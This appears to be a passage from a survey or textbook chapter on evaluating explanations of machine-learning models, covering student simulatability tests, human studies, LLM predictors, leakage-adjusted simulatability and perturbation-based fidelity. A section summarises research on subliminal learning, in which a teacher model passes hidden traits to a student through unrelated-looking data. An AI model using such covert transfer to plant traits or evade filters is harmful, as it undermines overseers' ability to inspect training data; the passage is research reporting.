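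Printing an approximation can make sense because the full predictor may be too long for any receiver to use, or because an analyst may need only a rough slope. But the approximation should be labeled as one, with a measure of how good it is. SmartAdditive, another evolved model, approximates more selectively. It prints a single slope for a feature only if a straight line accounts for more than 90% of the variation in that feature's learned curve, and otherwise prints a table of values. On the same data, it correctly gave x2 a table. A later version lowers the threshold to 70%, which makes the text shorter and less exact.

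A program can detect a mismatch without a language model by measuring the printed formula's fidelity to the predictor, with a set tolerance for numerical outputs. It should use the data sets from the accuracy evaluation and request predictions the same way that evaluation did, in case the regressor handles single cases and batches differently. It should also change one feature at a time and compare how the formula and the predictor respond, since high fidelity doesn't guarantee correct slopes.

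### What counts as the right answer

In some tests the right answer comes from running the fitted regressor, and in others it comes from the function that generated the data. The two answers usually agree when the regressor has learned the function well, but when it hasn't, different texts can score well depending on which answer is used.

Suppose the true function is y = 3·x0 + 2·x1, but a regressor has learned a slope of only 2.5 for x0. One test question is how much the prediction rises when x0 goes up by 1. If the grader uses the true function, a text that gives the regressor's actual slope may fail while a text that gives 3 will pass, so the test rewards describing the true function instead of the model.

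Grading every question about a model's predictions against the fitted model would fix this. A tester could find out how much the current scores depend on the difference by shuffling the outcomes in the data before fitting the regressor. The regressor would then learn a function very different from the original, and only a text that described the regressor would pass. Grading against the fitted model would also penalise HingeEBM for its printed slopes, if the test data had enough curves and bends to make those slopes wrong.

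## Testing what a student model or a person learns from explanations

A language model that can see HingeEBM's printed formula while answering may copy an answer from it. In a stricter test, the receiver studies examples with explanations, then predicts the explained model's outputs on new examples without explanations, so it has to rely on what it has learned.

### Withholding the explanation at test time

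Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, built such a test for machine receivers. They call the model being explained the teacher. The receiver is a student, another model that learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. The test has four steps:

1. Run the teacher on a set of examples and record its outputs.
2. Train one student on the examples and outputs alone.
3. Train a second student of the same type on the same examples and outputs, plus an explanation of each output.
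4. Give both students new examples without explanations, and count how often each one agrees with the teacher.

agreement(S) = Pr[ S(x) = T(x) ], with x drawn from the test examples

gain = agreement(student trained with explanations) − agreement(student trained without)

Agreement measures the student's fidelity to the teacher, so the gain from explanations depends on the test examples. Suppose a teacher approves exactly those applicants with steady income, and the postcode flag matches income for every applicant in the training data. A student can't learn from the teacher's outputs which of the two to use, but it can learn this from an attribution that gives all the credit to income. If the student without explanations relies on the flag, the gain is 50 percentage points over all eight possible applicants, but 0 on test applicants whose flag matches their income.

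An explanation containing all of the teacher's weights would get a perfect score. To prevent this, Pruthi and colleagues allowed only explanations that people can read, such as highlighted words. They also used several types of student, some of which could not have run the teacher's weights.

A student also needs some way to learn from highlighted words. One method works on the student's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each word. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

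penalty = λ · Σ eⱼ · log(eⱼ / aⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the student's attention to word j, eⱼ is spread evenly over the highlighted words and is nearly 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the explanation highlights one word, the sum is about 1.39 when that word gets 25% of the student's attention and about 0.69 when it gets 50%. The other method, multitask learning, trains the student to predict both the teacher's output and which words the explanation highlights. The two tasks share most of the student's weights, so training on one can improve the other. This method doesn't require the student to have an attention mechanism.

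Pruthi and colleagues first tested both methods on highlights that people had made in film reviews, with people's verdicts as the outputs. With 600 training reviews, the attention penalty raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Accuracy fell again as they removed more of the highlights. Multitask learning did not help until the student had 900 training reviews.

### Which attributions helped the students

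In the main experiment, the teacher was BERT-base, a 2018 language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven attribution methods, highlighting the top-scoring 10% of words for each so that every method provided the same amount of information. As controls, they added random explanations, which highlighted words chosen by chance, and trivial explanations, which revealed the teacher's output. The trivial explanations highlighted the first tenth of the review if the output was positive and the next tenth if it was negative.

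The table shows agreement with the teacher for five of the seven methods and for the controls. BiLSTM is an older and smaller type of network. Layer conductance is related to integrated gradients and measures importance through the units of one layer. "Attention" means the teacher's attention weights.

| Explanation | BERT-base, attention penalty, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 reviews |
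|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 93.6% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 94.0% | 77.1% |
| Gradient × input | 91.7% | 94.4% | 77.0% |
| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 94.1% | 79.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 94.5% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.1% |

Attention ranked first for all the BERT students, usually followed by integrated gradients, while LIME and plain gradients helped least. The rankings were fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 across student types and training methods, and 0.95 when only settings such as the student's size and learning rate changed.

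The BiLSTM column shows why random explanations are needed as a control. Attention raised agreement by 7 points, but random highlights raised it by 4.7 and trivial ones by 6.3. Pruthi and colleagues don't mark those last two increases as statistically significant, and both are smaller with 8,000 reviews. Still, any second task may help a small network train, so the fair measure of an attribution method is its lead over random highlights, which was 2.3 points for attention.

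The amount of training data also matters. Pruthi and colleagues trained a student model to answer questions about a passage, using explanations that linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage. The best way of using these explanations raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and by 2.9 with 4,000, but gave no benefit with 16,000. Here the student seems to have learned from the explanations only what it could have learned from more examples.

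### Explanations optimised for the student

If a student's agreement measures the quality of an explanation, a program can search for explanations that raise it. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, do this with two linked optimisations:

- The student learns to match the teacher's outputs and explanations.
- The explainer, which produces the teacher's explanations, changes so that the student agrees with the teacher more often on other examples, for which it gets no explanations.

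The teacher never changes. Training a student from scratch after every adjustment to the explainer would take too much computation, so the program alternates between small updates to the student and to the explainer. The explainer scores words by combining the teacher's attention heads. It learns only how much weight to give each head, and a constraint sets most of these weights to 0.

On film reviews, the learned explanations raised median agreement from 81.7% to 91.5% with 500 training reviews, compared with 84.8% for the best existing method. With 2,000 reviews, they reached 92.8%, while averaging the attention heads in the last layer reached 91.5%. The advantage was much smaller for images. With 9,000 training images, agreement was 85.2% without explanations, 86.0% with the learned ones and 85.9% when all the heads were averaged equally.

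Integrated gradients did much worse here than in the earlier study. It lowered agreement on film reviews from 83.4% to 81.8% with 1,000 reviews, and on images at every training size. The two studies used different models and converted the scores into training signals differently, so their rankings of the attribution methods may not generalize. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) extends this kind of test to student models that translate text.

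The learned explanations also matched human highlights in film reviews better than the existing methods did, and three volunteers ranked them first for images. These results are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging explanations by simulatability alone. Their main comparisons also lack random explanations, so those comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from having an extra training signal.

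### Learning the task instead of the teacher

A student can agree with a teacher more often just by getting better at the task. The BERT teacher classified 93.5% of test reviews correctly, so a student that ignored the teacher and always recognised the true sentiment would agree with it about 93.5% of the time. Among the BERT-base students trained on 1,000 reviews with the attention penalty, only the one that learned from attention exceeded that rate. Highlighting "dull" and "superb" may help a student recognise sentiment whether or not the teacher relies on those words.

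A student that has learned only the task will tend to disagree with the teacher on reviews the teacher gets wrong, while one that has learned the teacher's way of classifying reviews should repeat some of its mistakes. Reporting agreement separately for these reviews would help to distinguish the two.

Results can also depend on how capable the receiver is. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained language models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models to help them predict that behaviour. The explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, apparently because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Testing with a single weak receiver would have made them look successful.

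### Learning from content that nobody can read

Even a genuine gain doesn't show that the student learned from the part of the explanation that people can read. The clearest evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem to have nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their procedure:

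1. Instruct a language model to have a trait, for example by telling it that it loves cats. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher produce number sequences, and remove any that refer to the trait.
3. Fine-tune (train further) a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of these examples.
4. Ask the resulting student 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often the trait appears.

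A student trained only on numbers may then favour cats. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general finding for animal preferences in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, though some effect sizes differ. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

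Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that the connection between a preference and particular numbers is an accident of a network's initial weights, so only a student with nearly the same weights can learn the preference from the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites an example in which making a model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087", and putting "087" in its prompt could make it favour owls. This requirement of a shared base model may not always hold, since *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes the evidence on transfer between different models as mixed.

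That paper also shows that ordinary sentences can pass a trait from teacher to student. The teachers paraphrased texts, and strict filters kept only faithful paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 when the texts contradicted it. The effect also extends beyond preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned to approximate the function computed by a small random network, and none of the written instructions the researchers tried worked as well.

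A teacher's written explanation could therefore improve a student with the same base model for reasons unrelated to what it says. One control is to repeat the test with a student built on a different base model. Another is to have an unrelated model paraphrase the explanations, since rewording or shuffling the training data has destroyed the hidden signal in other experiments. In Pruthi and colleagues' test, both students get the teacher's outputs, so a signal hidden in those outputs can't by itself explain the gain. Their BiLSTM students, which share no weights with the teacher, also did better with attention than with random highlights.

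### Testing people before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured simulatability with 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews or judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each condition used one of five kinds of explanation:

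- LIME.
- Anchors.
- A series of small edits that changes the model's output.
- A prototype, meaning the learned example that most resembles the input. This requires a special model that classifies by such comparisons.
- A combination of the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The model had got half of the inputs wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

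The 2,166 responses showed few clear benefits. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 percentage points (margin of error 8.8), from an average of about 71% before explanations. Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (margin of error 8.6), from about 63%. These were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one on average. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants also saw the same material again in the second round, and no group repeated the test without explanations.

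An explanation can be accurate but useless for a new case. In one example, the anchor for a positive review was the single word "bittersweet". When an edit replaced it with "teary", among other changes, the model's output switched to negative. The anchor covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't help anyone predict the switch.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. The ratings didn't predict whether participants would answer correctly. People liked the combined explanations, but these didn't clearly improve their answers. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to asking people to judge explanations.

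The participants may have had too little contact with the model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested this by letting people edit inputs and see how the outputs and explanations changed. Their predictions on new examples were still just slightly better than guessing, and explanations didn't improve those predictions, even when the model was linear. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after design to compare people with language models as receivers of explanations.

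### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may learn more from an explanation when they are experts and it suits their usual way of learning. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach four chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal values that were stronger along the line of play it chose than along inferior lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and made puzzles from the positions that best displayed it.

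They first tested the concepts on a machine student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in the concepts' positions. They trained it on some of a concept's positions, labelled with AlphaZero's play, and tested it on others. As a control, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. They discarded concepts the student already knew, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test, which checked whether each concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people, removed 27.1% of the rest.

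The grandmasters first solved puzzles on three or four concepts. They were then shown AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words. After that, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

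The number of puzzles was small. The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the teaching and 24 out of 52 after it, and the fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. The second set may also have been easier, and there was no untaught group for comparison. The players might also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. The machine test controlled for this, but no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions as a control.

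The players' comments give some further evidence that they understood the ideas. On one concept, a grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and could explain what AlphaZero's moves achieved. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, which counted as a failure. Schut and colleagues suggest that these players had learned the concept but trusted more familiar strategies.

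### Where machine students and people came apart

Pruthi and colleagues also tried a version of their test on 30 crowdworkers. Each studied 40 film reviews with explanations, then predicted the model's outputs on 20 reviews without explanations. Accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, and attention showed no sign of the advantage it had given student models.

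The tests on machine students and on people differ in more than who receives the explanations. The machine students trained on at least 1,000 reviews, while the crowdworkers saw 40. The model had got half of the crowdworkers' reviews wrong, but the machine students faced an ordinary mix, where they could score well just by learning the task. Running the machine test on the same balanced set would show how much of the gap comes from the difference between machine students and people.

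Schut and colleagues' machine student had a different advantage. It was an earlier version of the teacher and already represented positions in a similar way, so a concept that it learned quickly might still be hard for a person. They acknowledge that teaching a machine may be inherently different from teaching people. Results can also differ between machine students. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that attributions put into words with a template produced gains when measured with a language-model predictor, but these gains did not carry over to trained students.

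Machine tests may still help researchers decide which explanations to try on people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a program on the information that participants in a planned study would see, including the explanations, and measure how well it answers the study's questions. In three kinds of task, one modelled on Hase and Bansal's forward test, when the program scored significantly higher with one explanation than with another, people showed a similar gap. The program is given the explanations at test time, so label leakage can raise its score. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to ignore small differences between programs and to use the method to choose explanations for a human study, which it can't replace.

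## Testing whether a language model predicts better with an explanation

Training a student for every kind of explanation is slow, and recruiting people is expensive. A quicker test gives the explanation to an existing language model, the predictor, and asks it what another model, the target, will answer next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied this idea to explanations that language models write themselves, but measured only how well the predictor did with the explanation in front of it. Later versions have two phases:

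1. The target answers a question, and a program collects an explanation of that answer.
2. In phase 1, the predictor sees the question, the target's answer and a new question. It predicts how the target will answer the new question.
3. In phase 2, the predictor sees the same material plus the explanation, and predicts again.
4. The target answers the new question, and a program marks both predictions.

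The gain, a measure of simulatability, is the phase 2 score minus the phase 1 score.

Phase 1 is needed because a capable predictor is often right without the explanation, which the reading tests for printed regressors didn't account for. Unlike a trained student, the predictor has the explanation while it answers. The explanation concerns a different question from the one being answered, which limits this problem, but the problem becomes serious if both questions depend on the same facts.

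### Six explanations of the same answers

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth ran this test on three small open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension data set in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Each of the 1,204 test items paired two questions about the same passage. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made the predictions, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the target's answer exactly, after minor tidying.

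Four of the six explanations came from an attribution method, a version of SHAP for generated text, which scored the sentences and words of the passage. A fixed template then quoted the top sentence, the top word or both, or GPT-4o-mini rewrote this evidence as a fluent sentence. The target wrote the other two explanations itself, either as a short justification after its answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

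| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word, quoted | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Length doesn't explain the ranking. For Llama, the reasoning and the rewritten attributions both averaged about 31 words, but the reasoning added 24.0 points and the attributions added 1.7. Llama's reasoning corrected 332 predictions but also made 43 correct ones wrong.

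The poor result for fluent rewriting is surprising, because the rewriter started from the same evidence as the templates. One of Hong and Roth's examples suggests a reason. The first question is who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805. The quoted sentence also mentions that the same engineer, Arthur Woolf, had invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804. The rewritten version keeps the patent but drops the invention. This makes it a more focused explanation of the first answer, but less useful to a predictor whose next question might be about 1804.

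The scores also depend on how the explanation is presented and which model is the predictor. Adding the top word to the quoted sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama, although it removed no information. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, Llama's reasoning still produced a gain of 17.9 points, but the gain from the quoted sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9. Hong and Roth describe the overall pattern as similar, which is fair for the reasoning. The quoted sentence, however, lost about three quarters of its gain, so no single score describes it across predictors.

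### Is the gain about the model or the task?

The predictor prompts printed in Hong and Roth's paper contain the two questions and the target's first answer, but not the passage. An explanation can therefore help just by revealing what the passage says. In one case, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the target would answer 1890. The target's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Given this reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the target would call the question unanswerable. Anyone with the passage could have made the same prediction without knowing anything about the target.

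Hong and Roth did check whether any sentence quoted from the passage would work as well. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the top one, so the choice of sentence matters. But the top sentence is usually the one relevant to the first answer, and SQuAD's unanswerable questions are deliberately similar to answerable ones. The second question may often depend on the same sentence, in which case the top sentence is simply the most useful part of the passage.

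A more revealing check gives the predictor one model's reasoning and asks it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning gained 24.0 points for Llama itself and an average of 18.2 for the other two. The full results, again in percentage points, are:

| Whose reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral's | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
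| Qwen's | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Comparing within a column is better, because explanations from every source helped least with Mistral. In each column, a model's own reasoning helped most, but only by 1.3 to 3.1 points more than the average of the other two sources. A model with no access to the target could provide between 87% and 94% of the gain.

Llama's reasoning improves predictions about Llama by 24 points, but Qwen's reasoning improves them by 22.8. Qwen's reasoning doesn't come from Llama's internal process, so it can only help through something that applies to both models, such as a fact in the passage, the correct answer, or a habit they share. The 24-point gain is therefore weak evidence that Llama's reasoning describes Llama in particular. The result doesn't show that Llama's reasoning is false, because a shared habit is still real information about Llama.

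This comparison has a flaw, since the borrowed reasoning may support a different first answer from the one the target gave. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues avoided this by borrowing explanations only from models that had given the same answer. Their questions were yes/no judgements about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the new profile differed from the first in one or two features. They reported the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

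normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise from 80% to 84% is a normalised gain of 20%. Averaged within each of five model families, the models' own explanations produced gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, and borrowed ones 28.0% to 33.2%. A model's own explanation did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, a small but statistically clear advantage in every family. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Their evidence supports this but, like Hong and Roth's, also indicates that around nine tenths of the benefit doesn't depend on such knowledge.

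### The same explanations in student training

Hong and Roth also ran a version of Pruthi and colleagues' student test, with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. Compared with training on answers alone, training on quoted sentences changed the student's exact match by −1.0 points with Llama as the teacher, 0.0 with Mistral and 0.2 with Qwen. Training on step-by-step reasoning raised it by 15.3 points with Llama but only 3.3 with Mistral. Mistral's short justifications did slightly better, raising it by 4.3 points.

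The students could read the passage when they answered, so a quoted sentence gave them no new information. This may be why its large gain disappeared. Hong and Roth report that the two kinds of test agree best for step-by-step reasoning. However, they calculated each correlation from six pairs of numbers (two closely related measures for each of three models), so the correlations mean little.

Even in the two-phase test, step-by-step reasoning doesn't always improve predictions more than justifications written after the answer. Hong and Roth's earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes/no questions that need general knowledge and come with no passage, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. With a weaker predictor, the average gain was 30.2 points from reasoning and 31.5 from justifications. With a stronger predictor, which had less to gain because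 it started from a higher score, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6.

The gains also depended on how the new question was constructed. With the weaker predictor, replacing a key term with a related one produced the largest gains in most comparisons. With the stronger predictor, changing a quantifier, such as "all birds" to "some birds", was among the best and most stable choices. A gain therefore depends on the combination of explanation, predictor and set of questions.

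### Predictors that don't need the explanation

A predictor may also score well because it can do the target model's task itself. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *ConSim*, a benchmark for comparing concept-based explanations of text classifiers. These explanations identify patterns in a classifier's internal values, describe each pattern by the words that activate it most, and score how much it contributes to each class. In the benchmark, a language model receives the explanations, sometimes with examples of the classifier's outputs, and then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts that come without explanations. This resembles the test on trained students, except that the predictor learns from its prompt.

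When the prompt used real class names, such as "surgeon", the explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring the explanations and classifying the texts itself, so they also ran the test with the class names replaced by labels such as "Class_0". With these labels, the explanations clearly helped.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined both situations more closely in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), using six data sets and four open predictors of up to 15 billion parameters. Like Hase and Bansal, they chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on about half of them, to penalise a predictor that merely solves the task. Even so, a predictor given only the task description and class names, without examples or an explanation, scored above 0.7 on several data sets.

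To see what this implies, let a be the share of the classifier's correct answers that the predictor matches, and b the share of its errors that the predictor matches. If half of the test cases are errors,

score = (a + b) / 2

A predictor that always gives the true class has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 0.5. A score of 0.7 requires a + b = 1.4. Since a can't exceed 1, b must be at least 0.4. If the predictor matches only 90% of the correct answers, b must be 0.5.

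So the predictor repeated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes before seeing any of its outputs, which means it can't have learned them from the classifier. More likely, some texts mislead both models or have doubtful labels in the data set. For example, a surgeon's biography that dwells on general practice may look like a physician's to any reader. A predictor can therefore still raise its score by making common mistakes, even though balancing the test set removes the advantage of knowing the true classes.

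The IMDB film reviews show the other extreme. Given only the class names, every predictor matched the true labels on more than 90% of reviews, but across all the prompts the predictors matched the classifier on only 45% to 53%. They were labelling the reviews themselves rather than predicting the classifier's output, even when the prompt included examples of that output.

Explanations added little on top of this. Poché and colleagues compared each prompt with one that was identical except for the explanation:

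- Concept-based explanations generally gained one to three points with three of the four predictors.
- LIME's attributions produced a significant gain with only one predictor.
- Written rationales produced no reliable gain. A separate small language model wrote them, since the classifiers can't write, so they were another model's guesses about the classifier.
- The fourth predictor, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation.

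The gains may be this small because the explanations contain little that is useful, or because the predictors do not use what the explanations contain. One comparison points to the second reason. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. The average score was 0.712 with either method. Instructing the predictor to imitate the classifier, even where the predictor disagreed with it, generally lowered the predictor's scores.

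Poché and colleagues note that these results don't prove the explanations went unused. The gains were clearest for texts labelled with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictor was less reliable on its own. Larger predictors, or ones that reason before answering, might also make better use of explanations.

### Hidden class names and a new form of leakage

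Replacing the class names with Class_0 and Class_1 prevents a predictor from answering "surgeon", but it then has to work out which label stands for which profession. An explanation can help it do that without describing how the classifier decides.

To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues invented a deliberately empty explanation that gives the class itself as the only concept. When the classes had their real names, it amounted to "the classifier answers 'surgeon' because of the concept 'surgeon'". It beat having no explanation by 0.2 points, which was not significant. When the names were hidden, the same explanation revealed that Class_0 means "surgeon". It then beat having no explanation by 13.8 points and came first, 2.2 points ahead of the best real method, which used a sparse autoencoder.

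Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't solve this, since "teeth" reveals the class "dentist" almost as well as the name does. The earlier rankings, made with class names hidden, may therefore partly measure how clearly each method's concepts identify the classes. Those rankings were similar for GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models, but all three could have been using the same clues.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

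Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for explanations that give away the answer. Their setting is simpler than the two-phase test, because the predictor sees an explanation of the very output it has to predict. They trained a language model called T5 as the predictor and had it make three predictions for each case: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it gets the output right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The score then takes three steps:

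1. Divide the cases into leaking and non-leaking ones.
2. Within each group, calculate the gain, meaning accuracy from input and explanation minus accuracy from the input alone.
3. Average the two gains with equal weight, however many cases each group has.

LAS = ½ · (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak, meaning that they give away the answer. Among those 90, the predictor is right 60 times from the input alone and 90 times with the explanation, a gain of 33.3 points. Among the other 10, it is right 6 times from the input alone and 4 times with the explanation, a loss of 20 points. The ordinary gain is 94 − 66 = 28 points. The leakage-adjusted score is only (33.3 − 20)/2, or about 6.7, because it gives the 10 explanations that don't leak, which mislead the predictor overall, the same total weight as the 90 that do.

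The correction can reverse a ranking. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the predictor reached 92.3% accuracy with one model's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people. After the correction, the model's explanations scored −1.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the human-written explanations scored 14.7.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. A good reason for an answer usually makes the answer obvious, and they estimated that people's explanations leaked in about 85% of cases on the everyday-knowledge questions and 97% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Their score only keeps the leaking cases from obscuring the results in the others.

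The score can be imprecise, because with 97% leakage the remaining 3% of cases determine half of it. The division into groups is also rough, since a predictor that guesses among three answers will be right a third of the time, so some explanations will count as leaking by luck. Three of the researchers took the predictor's role for 600 cases and found 87 leaks that T5 had missed, while T5 flagged 45 that they had not.

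The score also doesn't transfer directly to the tests above, because an explanation can leak different information in each test, and each needs its own check. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the predictor already had the first answer, and the explanation could leak facts needed for the second. In the test with hidden class names, the explanation leaked the meaning of the labels.

### A usable protocol

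A tester can guard against most of these problems by choosing the cases and the comparisons carefully:

1. **Give the predictor the same task materials in both phases.** If the target reads a passage, the predictor should read it too, with and without the explanation.
2. **Give extra weight to the target's errors.** Make them about half of the test cases, and report the gain on errors and on correct answers separately. Prefer tasks where the predictor can't easily guess the right answer.
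3. **Choose the cases before seeing any predictions.** Keeping only those that the predictor got wrong in phase 1 would make almost any second attempt look like an improvement.
4. **Run the target more than once on each new question.** If its answers vary, no predictor can always be right. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%, compared with a measured 35.6%.
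5. **Use several predictors and several ways of writing new questions.** Report each result separately, because an average would hide a case like Llama-3.1-8B, which explanations made worse.
6. **Repeat the test on different samples.** Report the size of the gain and its uncertainty as well as whether it is significant.

The tester should then compare the explanation with four alternatives, since each rules out a different reason for a gain:

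| Alternative | What it means if the real explanation does better |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The explanation helped this predictor |
| A random explanation in the same format | The choice of content mattered |
| An explanation that only gives away the answer or class | The explanation did more than leak a label |
| Another model's explanation of the same answer | The explanation carried information specific to the target |

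The last comparison is the most demanding, and it can be too strict. If two models reach an answer in the same way, a faithful explanation of one will also fit the other, and the comparison will show almost no difference. A small difference therefore doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful, but it does mean that the predictor's gain can't be used as evidence that the target has described itself.

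All of this multiplies the number of runs, but using a language model as the predictor is cheap compared with paying people to make the predictions. The original *ConSim* experiments with GPT-4o-mini covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7.

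## Testing feature importance by changing the input

When one model predicts another's answers, its accuracy depends partly on what it had already learned. A tester can check feature-importance scores more directly by changing the input, running the explained model again, and comparing the new output with the one the scores imply.

The loan scorer f = 2·x1·x2 + x3 shows how this works. For the applicant (1,1,1), f gives 3. The Shapley values for income, low debt and the postcode flag are (1,1,1), while the occlusion scores are (2,2,1). Suppose that deleting a feature means setting it to 0, and that deleting several features should lower the output by the sum of their scores. There are seven possible deletions:

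| Deleted | Actual drop in f | Drop implied by Shapley values | Drop implied by occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Low debt | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Flag | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income and low debt | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Income and flag | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Low debt and flag | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Occlusion gives the correct drop for deleting income alone and for deleting income and the flag together. For deleting income and low debt together, it implies a drop of 4, but the actual drop is 2, which the Shapley values give correctly.

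A tester who deletes one feature at a time will therefore find occlusion perfect, because occlusion scores record exactly those deletions. A tester who deletes all three at once will find the Shapley values perfect, because they always add up to the difference from the baseline. The comparison also depends on how the errors are combined. Over all seven possible deletions, occlusion is exactly right five times and the Shapley values three times, but occlusion's mistakes are larger, so its average squared error is 1.14, compared with 0.57 for the Shapley values. The average absolute error is 0.57 for both.

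No set of three scores could correctly predict the effects of all seven deletions. The scores must be (2,2,1) to match the single deletions, but those scores give the wrong effect for deleting income and low debt together.

### Infidelity and correlation

Yeh and colleagues turned this comparison into a general measure, infidelity, in 2019:

infidelity = average of [ Σ Iᵢ·φᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

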